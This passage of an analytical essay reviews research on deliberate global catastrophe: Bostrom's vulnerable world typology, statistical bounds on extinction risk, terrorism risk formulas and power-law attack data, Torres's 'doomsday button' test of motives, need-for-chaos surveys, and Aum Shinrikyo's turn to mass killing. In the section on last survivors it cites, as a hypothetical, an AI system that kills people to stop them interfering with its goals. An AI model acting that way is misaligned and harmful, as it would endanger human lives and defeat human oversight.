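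The formula leaves out that people differ in ability as well as in willingness, and that they influence each other. Bostrom expects that after a first attack, the idea of a second would occur to people everywhere. If attacks cluster like this, then for the same average number of attacks, more years will pass without any. This makes a catastrophe less likely if one attack is enough to cause it. If it takes hundreds, as it would with easy nukes, clustering can make a catastrophe more likely, because a bad year may contain enough attacks.

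Motive also matters when a catastrophe would take many attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation collapses if it suffers 200 independent attacks in a year, and that the expected number is 250. Collapse is then nearly certain. If people become half as willing to attack, the expected number falls to 125 and collapse becomes very unlikely, even though just as many people have the weapon.

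Bostrom answers that nobody can know in advance how many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation. A future weapon might let an average person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and he treats each of these orders of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the apocalyptic residual then saves civilisation only if the number of attackers needed lies between the old size of the residual and the new one. A factor of two is about three-tenths of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers between three and six orders of magnitude, halving the residual helps in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, which is the size of reduction that Bostrom suggests. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of people with access.

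### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

Bostrom also considers dangers other than easily available weapons. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who would do the damage and what would lead them to do it, so his typology links kinds of actors to kinds of catastrophes.

Easy nukes are the main example of **type 1**, in which almost anyone could do the damage. A type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. The people who do it have very unusual motives, but so many people have the means that some of them are bound to have such motives.

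**Type 2a** concerns a few powerful actors, usually states, who have strong reasons to do something terrible. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a Cold War in which neither superpower could count on retaliating, so whichever side attacked first might have escaped almost unharmed. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million leaders would ever launch such an attack, a handful of leaders with the power to do so would pose little danger. The danger is serious when the situation would tempt a normal leader. But because there are so few actors, a change of attitude in even a few states could help a great deal. He adds that the same weapons would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

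In **type 2b**, many people each do a little damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. People's motives here are ordinary, chiefly money and convenience, and changing them would achieve little. Suppose an action saves each person a small part of their income, but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would prevent only the disasters in which the saving lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

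Finally, **type 0** is a technology with a hidden flaw that leads responsible people to cause a disaster by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into a strange form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely improbable, but their calculations could be wrong. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. Bostrom reserves type 0 for cases in which everyone involved would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate. If the builders of the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first, that would have been closer to type 2a.

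Research on people who want to destroy the world is directly relevant to type 1 but barely relevant to the others. In types 2a and 2b, most people in the same position would act in much the same way, so studying their incentives is more useful. For type 0, the actors' care and competence matter most. Bostrom argues that the types may also call for different remedies, such as intense surveillance for type 1 and much stronger global governance for type 2a.

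### Doubts about the hypothesis

The claim that only access matters is most convincing if destructive power will spread to millions of people. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for individuals and small groups, and warns that relying too heavily on governance has its own dangers.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen regards the two hypotheses as the ends of a continuum and doubts that anyone can test either in the usual way, because they concern every technology people might ever invent. The invention of a cheap doomsday device would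 refute the friendly hypothesis, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

Nielsen also objects to judging each invention's danger in isolation. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings, a fire brigade and safety laws. Similarly, a commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum discussion of a draft of Bostrom's paper, suggests that drawing some white balls (beneficial inventions) lightens the color of the balls still in the urn. For example, a century of medical progress has made a human-caused pandemic less dangerous than it would have been.

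However, defences do not always arrive in time. In the comments on another forum post, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author argues that cheap enough vaccines or protective equipment could cancel out an engineered disease. A critic replies that an antidote must be distributed as well as invented. An attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while the protection has to work everywhere and all the time. The critic admits, though, that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

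Nielsen thinks that people's views on the question depend a good deal on their training. An economist and a security expert have different intuitions about what nature allows and what defences are possible. Expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. For most of his life Nielsen assumed the world was friendly, but he now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

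## Why the probability of an attack cannot be estimated like that of an asteroid

The formula for access and motive used an invented figure for the chance that a given person would use a weapon, because nobody knows the real one. Researchers have better evidence for natural hazards, because they can count craters and date eruptions. They can also use the length of time humanity has existed to set an upper limit on the total risk from natural hazards, including undiscovered ones.

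### What a long record of survival rules out

Suppose natural causes have the same chance *m* of wiping out humanity every year. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − *m*. The chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of fossils of modern humans found in Ethiopia, is

(1 − *m*)^200,000.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10 per cent chance of surviving the roughly 200,000 years it has existed. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Counting instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the first bound to 1 in 870,000.

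These figures describe how lucky humanity would have been to survive at a given level of risk. They don't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the true risk is below 1 in 87,000, since that also depends on how plausible each level was to begin with. But other evidence is consistent with this upper limit. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth only about once every six million years.

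Humanity's long survival might not show that the past was safe, because nobody would be here to estimate the risk if humanity had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examine this problem with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own history. In the simplest, the ability has the same probability of arising every year. Suppose it takes a million years on average, while extinction usually comes within a thousand. Nearly all such species die out first, and the few that develop the ability do so unusually early, typically after about a thousand years. Their scientists would therefore find a short history, so a history of 200,000 years is still evidence against a high extinction rate. In this model, correcting for the bias raises the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

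The reply fails if science takes a fixed amount of time to develop. If no species could develop it in under 200,000 years, every species that did would have a record at least that long, however great the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because the pace of development evidently varied among humans. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is at best suggestive, since a species can make art long before it can date fossils.

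The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. By the same formula, a yearly extinction risk of 2.8 per cent would give humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving that long, so survival since 1945 is modest evidence against any higher risk. At that rate, extinction within a century would be about 94 per cent likely, so 80 years is too short a record to distinguish a fairly safe world from one where extinction within a century is almost certain. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although the weapons and the number of states that hold them have changed a great deal since 1945. There is no such record for weapons that nobody has built yet.

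Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they have to use a different kind of argument to support this. During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound on natural extinction risk. This calculation multiplies Kennedy's impression by an assumed chance of extinction, and they acknowledge that the comparison is speculative.

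### Attackers respond to defences

Attackers react to what defenders do, so a longer record of past attacks would not fully solve the problem of estimating their probability. Suppose a country has ten sites to protect, and at any moment each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unguarded. A storm that hits one site at random will hit an unguarded one 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who can see all ten will find at least one unguarded 65 per cent of the time.

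Attackers can also try again. As with Torres's button-holders, small chances add up over many attempts, and they add up faster if the attacker learns from each failure. (Defenders learn too, and a failed attempt may end in arrest.)

For similar reasons, multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can be badly misleading. Three safeguards that each fail 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, will all fail together one time in a million. But a corrupt insider with the keys to all three can defeat them together, and the chance of that depends on how likely someone is to corrupt such an insider.

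A common formula for terrorism risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that methods based on this formula, then used to protect American infrastructure, can direct money to the wrong places. One reason is that the formula leaves out any connection between its factors.

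For example, suppose a depot is equally likely to be well or badly guarded in any given year. An attack would succeed 10 per cent of the time in a well-guarded year and 90 per cent in a badly guarded one. An attacker who watches the guards never strikes in a well-guarded year, but has a 20 per cent chance of striking in a badly guarded one. On average, the threat is 10 per cent and the vulnerability 50 per cent, so the formula gives a 5 per cent yearly chance of a successful attack. The real figure is 9 per cent, because attacks happen only in badly guarded years. For a second depot, with the same average threat and a constant vulnerability of 60 per cent, the formula gives 6 per cent. A funder relying on the formula would therefore protect the second depot, although the first is in more danger.

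Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider attackers who know the defender's risk estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, which leaves the third. The experts' ranking is wrong because the attacker has read it. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. The experts would then be right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate if the attacker had followed it instead.

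Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan and reduce its death toll to 100,000, or prepare for both and reduce either toll to 200,000. If the attacker simply chooses the plan more likely to succeed, the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and will switch to A if it won't. The table shows how many lives each defence would be expected to save.

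| Defence | Attacker cannot check plan B | Attacker can check plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Prepare for both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The better defence depends on what the attacker will be able to learn, which the defender may not know. The research also raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 72 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why even excellent experts may give the wrong probability, because the attacker will act on information that the experts don't have.

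Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case. Another approach, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes from Cox's earlier paper, is to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and plan accordingly. These methods help defenders decide where to put guards, but they are not designed to supply a reliable probability of attack. The second also requires knowing what the attacker wants.

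### What attack statistics can tell us

Individual attacks may be unpredictable even though large numbers of them follow a pattern, as is true of births. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) looked for such a pattern in a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, to test whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. Those attacks killed 2,749 people in New York, while the next-largest attack in the database, a coordinated truck bombing in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500.

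Most of the attacks killed only a few people, but the distribution of death tolls has a heavy tail, meaning that very large attacks were much more common than they would be if tolls followed a bell curve. Above about ten deaths, the record fits a power law, in which the probability of exactly *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−2.4. The probability of at least *x* deaths is then proportional to *x*^−1.4, so attacks become about 25 times rarer each time the minimum toll rises tenfold.

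A simplified version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks in the database that killed at least ten people, excluding 11 September itself. Under the power law, the chance that any given attack of this kind would kill at least 2,749 people is (2,749 ÷ 10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The chance of at least one attack that large among the 994 is therefore about 32 per cent.

The full method accounts for how much the answer depends on a few large attacks. Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the record, fitted the curve to each, and averaged the results. This gave about 30 per cent, or 35 per cent when they also let the starting point of the tail vary. Two other curves fitted the data about equally well and gave 19 and 11 per cent. They concluded that an attack on that scale had an 11 to 35 per cent chance of happening at some point in those 40 years, so it was not highly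 improbable.

They also forecast that the chance of at least one attack as large as 11 September between 2012 and 2021 would be 19 to 46 per cent if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, but only 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400. A single decade can hardly test such a forecast, since neither an attack of that size nor the lack of one would be very surprising.

The method treats attacks as independent draws from one unchanging worldwide process. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduces the paper and the published responses, notes that some discussants questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe it in a strong sense or over very long periods, but they think it holds well enough for worldwide data over a few decades. The estimate also depends on the data. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*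 (2014) objects that the database defines terrorism so broadly that it includes some war crimes. With a second database, which uses an even broader definition, Clauset and Woodard's estimate rises to 53 per cent, with a range of 12 to 85 per cent.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk of extinction from biological attacks by extrapolating from smaller attacks, a calculation it calls "naive". Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism suggests that the chance of an attack killing at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−0.5. Extending that curve puts the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people at about 14 in a million. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks that large eventually lead to extinction, the yearly risk is about 1.4 in a million.

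Small changes in the curve greatly change the estimated probability of an attack that kills five billion people. An exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make it about nine times smaller, and the 1.4 that Clauset and Woodard found for terrorism in general would make it about 500 million times smaller. Their three curves give fairly similar probabilities for an attack the size of 11 September because all three roughly fit the data up to that size. Five billion deaths is almost two million times as many, and there are no data to show which curve, if any, still holds there.

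There is also little reason to expect one curve to fit attacks of every size. Most recorded attacks used guns and explosives, and data on ordinary bombings can't show how a weapon that could kill billions would behave. The attackers are likely to differ too. A group that bombs a market to frighten a government needs that government to survive, so its attacks reveal little about someone who wants everybody dead. Clauset and Woodard say that their method does not address who carries out the attacks. They hope that similar work will help estimate the chances of even larger attacks, including nuclear and biological ones, but this requires assuming that the same processes produce both the smaller and the larger attacks.

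The same objection applies to reassuring extrapolations. The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits more than a hundred types of curve to the worst years for deaths in conflict, and its answer, given in the rest of the title, is "not on priors". But in the worst year in its data, conflict killed 0.63 per cent of the world's population, so the curves have to be extended to a death rate about 160 times the highest in the record.

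In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) criticises Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. He points out that even the most favourable published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude lower, and that Ord offers little else to support his figure. Ord relies partly on the growing number of people who will have access to biotechnology. In the comments, a critic replies that no empirical evidence could yet exist about what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to treat the historical record as a limit on the risk, but it does not support 1 in 30 in particular.

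### The last survivors

Even a weapon that killed billions would probably leave survivors. If a catastrophe killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people, 800,000 would still be alive. *Extinction of the human species* notes that people live in a very wide range of environments, and that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed nearly all of them and left the rest unable to support themselves or have children.

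Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, treat this as the last of three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe happens, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. If *c* and *g* were each 10 per cent and *e* were 1 per cent, *p* would be 1 in 10,000.

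For a large asteroid, astronomers can estimate *c*, and *g* is close to 1 because the damage spreads worldwide before anyone can respond. With an attacker, the three factors may rise together. An attacker who waits for a way past all the defences instead makes *c* smaller, but makes *g* and *e* much larger if the attack comes. The formula allows for this in principle, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier failures, but figures for *g* and *e* taken from natural disasters would then be far too low. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled how the layers affect each other.

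To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe has to reach everyone. It might be everywhere at once, like radiation from an exploding star, or spread with people, like a disease, though diseases have trouble reaching submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a danger that does neither would need extraordinary bad luck to reach everyone by chance. They call the remaining possibility, that someone deliberately goes after the survivors, "agency risk", and point out that such an agent could anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them.

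An eruption might still cause extinction by ruining harvests for long enough, but it cannot search for survivors. If 20 isolated groups live through the first years after an eruption, and each then has an independent 50% chance of dying out, the chance that all 20 die out is about one in a million. If something is hunting the groups, their fates are not independent, because whatever allows it to find and kill one group may work on the others.

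Human attackers would find it very hard to hunt down the survivors of a catastrophe. They would have to live through it themselves, keep their transport and communications working in a ruined world, and go on wanting to kill people for what might be years. A deliberate attack also need not involve pursuit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic released by terrorists as malicious in origin, but in its final stage the disease spreads without direction, and an isolated island might escape it. Their example of an agent that might kill the remaining survivors is an AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals.

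## What an agent would have to want

A person who hunted down the last survivors of a catastrophe would end up as the only human alive, and humanity would die out when that person did. Anyone who sets out to cause human extinction, and understands what it involves, therefore has to accept being part of it. That excludes most of the people and governments that come to mind as threats.

### The doomsday button

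Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it on purpose. If the button causes extinction, Torres argues, a human who presses it must meet two conditions. They must not care about surviving the catastrophe, which Torres calls being suicidal, and they must want every other human dead, which Torres calls being omnicidal. (A machine might not have to accept its own end, since it need not die with humanity.)

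Most terrorists and states fail at least one condition. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland, and Torres points out that destroying the world would have defeated that goal. North Korea's leaders may want to rule the world, but a nuclear winter would make it hard for them to hold any territory. Suicide bombers accept their own deaths, usually so that their group will survive, which means they don't want everyone dead. Torres found no notable religious group that met both conditions. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board an alien spacecraft, but they did not try to kill the rest of humanity.

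The test can give different answers for the same group. In August 2016, Torres listed the Islamic State among movements that had advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". That December, Torres grouped it with the IRA, arguing that weapons of total destruction would interfere with its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. Both readings are defensible, because the group had both a prophecy about the end of the world and territory to govern, and anyone applying the test has to guess which mattered more.

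The two conditions are also stricter than extinction requires, because a person can want humanity to die out without being willing to die early or to kill anyone. In 2010 James Lee, an environmentalist, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded, among other things, that people stop having children. Torres imagines offering him a button that would sterilise everyone on Earth, and thinks he would probably have pressed it. Humanity would then die out within about a century, but Lee and everyone else could live out their natural lives.

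### Collapse and stagnation need less

Torres says that someone who wants civilisation to collapse, or to stop progressing for good, could be suicidal, omnicidal or neither, but not both. The wording is slightly off, since an agent who wanted everyone else dead but hoped to live would be aiming at a population of one. Still, a person could try to cripple civilisation permanently without wanting to hurt anybody. Ted Kaczynski did kill people, but his stated goal was to destroy the technological basis of society, by a revolution that might or might not be violent. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that did this.

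Many more agents could cause stagnation than would choose extinction, because an agent can cause stagnation without seeing it as a catastrophe. A dictator who conquered the world would want living subjects. Torres also lists two religious goals as possible causes of stagnation: al-Qaeda's goal of worldwide Islamic law, and the "dominionist" Christian goal of government that follows biblical law. Supporters of these goals presumably believe they would be improving the world.

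Whether a worldwide theocracy would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what we take humanity's potential to be, and people disagree about that far more than about whether extinction is bad. The regime would also have to be permanent, which its founders cannot ensure just by wanting it.

### Four aims

In 2023 Torres replaced the choice between extinction and stagnation with four possible aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. An agent can have more than one of these aims, but Torres argues that many have only one as their ultimate goal.

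Torres also claims that aims are "largely orthogonal" to motives, meaning that knowing why someone wants a catastrophe reveals little about which one they want. The table sorts some well-known cases by aim and motive.

| Motive | Kill a large part of humanity | Destroy civilisation | Start an apocalyptic war | Cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecy | – | – | James Ellison | – |
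| Protecting nature | RISE | Ted Kaczynski | – | Gaia Liberation Front |
| Ending suffering | – | – | – | Guy Bartkus |
| Personal hatred | – | – | – | Eric Harris (disputed) |

Ellison led an American Christian militia and, according to the forum essay *Who shapes global risk*, believed that a race war had to precede the Second Coming of Christ. RISE meant to spare only its own small circle. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto, which Kallenborn and Ackerman cite, calls humankind a "virus" that must be removed from the planet. Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025. Lawfare describes his ideology as "promortalist", a view that welcomes death, and links it to a movement that celebrates the end of all sentient life. Harris was one of the two students who carried out the 1999 Columbine school massacre.

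The environmentalists are the best evidence for the claim, because they shared a broad motive but had three different aims. Extinction also appears as an aim under three different motives.

The empty cells suggest that motive and aim are only partly independent. Someone who wants to end suffering has little reason to want a war or a collapse that leaves survivors. Religious prophecies of the end usually promise that a chosen few will be saved, and a believer who expects to be among them does not want everyone dead. Kallenborn and Ackerman note exceptions, in which believers accept that all physical life will end but expect to continue in some immortal form. Torres's only example of personal hatred of civilisation as a whole is a hypothetical person, modelled on a Colorado welder who flattened buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer. A motive does seem to rule out some aims without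 determining which one a person will have, but a few selected cases cannot measure how closely the two are related.

A group's members may not even share its aim. Aum Shinrikyo's leader thought the cult had to set off the apocalypse, but *Who shapes global risk* reports that Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence, interviewed members after the Tokyo attack and concluded that they expected outsiders to start a nuclear war. They believed the cult would help them survive it, and that they would then rebuild the world and hold power in Japan.

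### How the aim limits the means

RISE's members planned to repopulate the Earth, so they needed a habitable planet and a way to survive the catastrophe themselves. The Gaia Liberation Front wanted no human survivors but wanted the rest of nature to live, and *Who shapes global risk* reports that it considered nuclear war too destructive. Ellison wanted a war, which requires people on both sides able to fight, so a disaster that killed everyone at once would have been useless to him.

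These limits apply to what an agent would choose, but the outcome could be worse than the agent intended. A plan to kill almost everyone and spare a few leaves very little room for error. If RISE had been able to carry out its plan, a miscalculation might have caused extinction, even though its members would presumably have refused to press a button that killed them too. Anyone who used only the button test to decide whom to worry about would have overlooked RISE.

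### What the button can show

Pressing the button takes a second and requires no sacrifice, skill or accomplices, so almost nothing separates wishing for extinction from causing it. A real plot might take years, during which a despairing person may recover, quarrel with accomplices or get caught. Someone who would press the button on a bad day might therefore never attempt a real attack. A refusal is more informative, at least about deliberate extinction, because someone who would not press the button is unlikely to spend years working towards the same result. The difference between the button and a real plot will shrink if technology makes mass destruction easier, as Torres expects.

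When Torres applies the test to particular people, the answers are guesses. Torres thinks that Harris and Dylan Klebold would plausibly have pressed the button, and that Lee and Kaczynski probably would have pressed theirs. All four are now dead. Torres also assumes that the Columbine killers had extended their hatred from their schoolmates to the whole world, which is most of what the test is meant to find out.

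Writers disagree about what Harris wanted, although he left diaries. *Who shapes global risk* reads them as expressing a wish to "kill mankind". In *Influences on the Ideology of Eric Harris*, the psychologist Peter Langman says Harris believed he would restart natural selection and eliminate "inferior beings". That implies Harris thought some people deserved to live, probably including himself. If so, he might have refused to press a button that killed everyone, and he belongs in the table under killing a large part of humanity.

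Asking living people does not fully solve the problem, because they can say yes without having to act on it. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, said he would gladly sacrifice himself if there were a button that would kill millions of people. He never had to prove it, and millions of deaths would fall far short of extinction. Groups may also have practical reasons to talk about the end of the world. *Who shapes global risk* cites Justin Meggitt's warning that analysts apply the label "apocalyptic terrorism" too readily. Some groups use such language to recruit, retain members in hard times or strengthen their bargaining position, and they use it more or less as their fortunes change.

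### Surveys of destructive wishes

Political scientists have asked ordinary people something a little like the button question. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) report eight surveys conducted in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants in total. They define the "need for chaos" as a wish to tear down the existing order so that something new can begin. To measure it, they asked people to rate their agreement with seven statements on a seven-point scale, including "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things".

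Most people disagreed with the statements. In the first survey, of 1,004 American adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 out of 7. A minority scored much higher. Because agreeing with any of the seven statements raised the score, people who tend to agree with any survey statement would look destructive. Petersen and colleagues therefore added two statements in favour of order, and the scores followed a very similar pattern.

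In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the seven statements to 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. One statement, about fantasising that a natural disaster will kill most of humanity so that a small group can start again, closely resembles the plan of RISE. Arceneaux and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort people by their pattern of answers, and found four groups.

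| Group | Share of people, by country | Average agreement with the disaster fantasy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 60–70% | 1.3 |
| Rebuilders | 8–13% | 3.5 |
| Medium Chaos | 15–21% | 3.7 |
| High Chaos | 3–10% | 6.1 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so only the High Chaos group agreed with the fantasy on average. The Rebuilders mostly wanted to tear down institutions and replace them, and had little interest in destruction for its own sake. The Medium Chaos group is hard to interpret because its members also tended to choose the middle of other scales, and those in the United States and Britain were prone to admit that they don't take surveys seriously.

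Published figures for how many Americans want chaos vary widely because they include different groups. The High Chaos group made up 5 per cent of the American sample. Adding the Rebuilders gives 15 per cent, the figure in Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*. The earlier preprint *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors* said that chaotic motivations had "some hold" in up to 40 per cent of the population. That figure includes people who merely did not disagree with the statements, according to the notes to a podcast interview with Arceneaux (Elwood 2021, *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?*).

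Even 5 per cent of American adults is about 13 million people, and hardly any of them will ever try to destroy anything on a large scale. One reason is that the statements are about feelings and fantasies. In the disaster fantasy, the respondent only has to imagine a natural disaster killing people. Many high scorers may not want violence at all. PsyPost's *Need for chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* (2022) reports the researchers' view that a considerable fraction of them imagine rebuilding institutions peacefully.

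Petersen and colleagues also set out to explain behaviour much milder than an attack. A one-standard-deviation increase in the need for chaos was associated with an increase of about 10 percentage points in people's stated willingness to share hostile political rumours.

*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) compared the need for chaos with people's willingness to support or join in illegal or violent action on behalf of their group. The survey covered a non-representative sample of 817 German speakers. The correlation was 0.35, so one measure accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in the other. Both measures were self-reported. Average agreement with the disaster fantasy was 1.6 out of 7.

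None of the seven statements describes the death of everyone, including the respondent, so a person could agree strongly with all of them without meeting either of the conditions for deliberate extinction. Petersen and colleagues argue that the need for chaos arises when people who crave status feel shut out and see disorder as a way to rise. Such people need a society in which to gain status, which makes the need for chaos an even poorer guide to who would want extinction.

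A survey that did ask about extinction would face a different difficulty, because false positives could far outnumber sincere answers. If one person in a million sincerely wanted everyone dead, a sample of 12,250 people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including even one of them. If 1 per cent of the sample said yes as a joke or without reading the question, the survey would record more than 120 false positives.

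## Ideological and idiosyncratic actors

If only one person in a million wants everyone dead, a survey will not find them. Researchers have studied the few people who published a doctrine of destruction or acted on one, along with lone attackers who seemed to have no doctrine. Hardly any wanted human extinction. Several wanted a catastrophe they expected to survive, and of these Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, made the most serious attempt to cause one.

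### How Aum Shinrikyo came to want a war

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group with fifteen followers and initially aimed to save the world. *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*, a scholarly profile of the group, traces how that aim changed. By 1987 Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, was warning that materialism, environmental damage and bad karma were leading to a global catastrophe. He taught that Aum could prevent it if enough people gave up their ordinary lives and reached enlightenment. At this stage the prophecy gave Aum a reason to recruit and did not require anyone to die.

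Aum's training was harsh and few people wanted it. In 1988 Asahara grew frustrated and began to beat reluctant members. That autumn a man died during ascetic exercises, and the leaders hid his death. A member who had helped hide it later decided to leave and speak out, so Asahara ordered his murder.

Asahara justified the killing with a doctrine he called *poa*. In Tibetan Buddhism, a practice with a similar name is supposed to help a dying person's consciousness leave the body and move towards Buddhahood. Asahara taught that an advanced teacher could also bring the death about. On this view, someone who attacked Aum was building up bad karma and would suffer for it through many future lives, so killing him was a kindness. In November 1989, members acted on the same reasoning when they murdered a lawyer who was investigating Aum, along with his wife and infant son. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor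 Asahara chose for the task, said he had felt elated.

The doctrine of *poa* set no limit on how many people Aum could kill, and in 1990 Asahara gave up on saving most people. Aum's parliamentary candidates had all lost badly that February and the press had ridiculed them, which Asahara blamed on a conspiracy. At a seminar that spring, he announced that the world had rejected the truth, that only his followers would be saved, and that mass destruction was needed to purify the world and punish wrongdoers. He expected the final war in 1999, then moved the date up to 1997 and again to 1995.

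From 1990, Aum members with scientific training worked on biological and chemical weapons in secret laboratories. Several attempts to use the biological weapons failed. In June 1994, Aum released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. The subway attack on 20 March 1995 killed thirteen and injured thousands. Within months, 80 to 90 per cent of the members had left. Those who stayed eventually renounced violence and *poa*. Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in 2018.

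The profile suggests that Aum attacked the subway probably to cause chaos and prevent a police raid, whereas Torres describes the attack as an attempt to "knock over the first domino of the apocalypse". Asahara had learned two days earlier that a raid was likely, and the attack struck the district that contains the National Police Agency. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, told Shainberg that he agreed the attack was improvised, but that Aum had been planning a much larger one for November to start a third world war. If Lifton is right, Aum did have an apocalyptic plan, but the subway attack was mainly an effort to avoid arrest.

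It is also unclear how many members shared the plan. The members whom Juergensmeyer interviewed expected outsiders to start the war and expected to survive it. Lifton also found an expectation of survival in his interviews. Several former members told him of a vision in which cities burn and fall into the sea while a small group from Aum goes on meditating in one quiet corner. But Lifton thought Aum itself meant to start the war.

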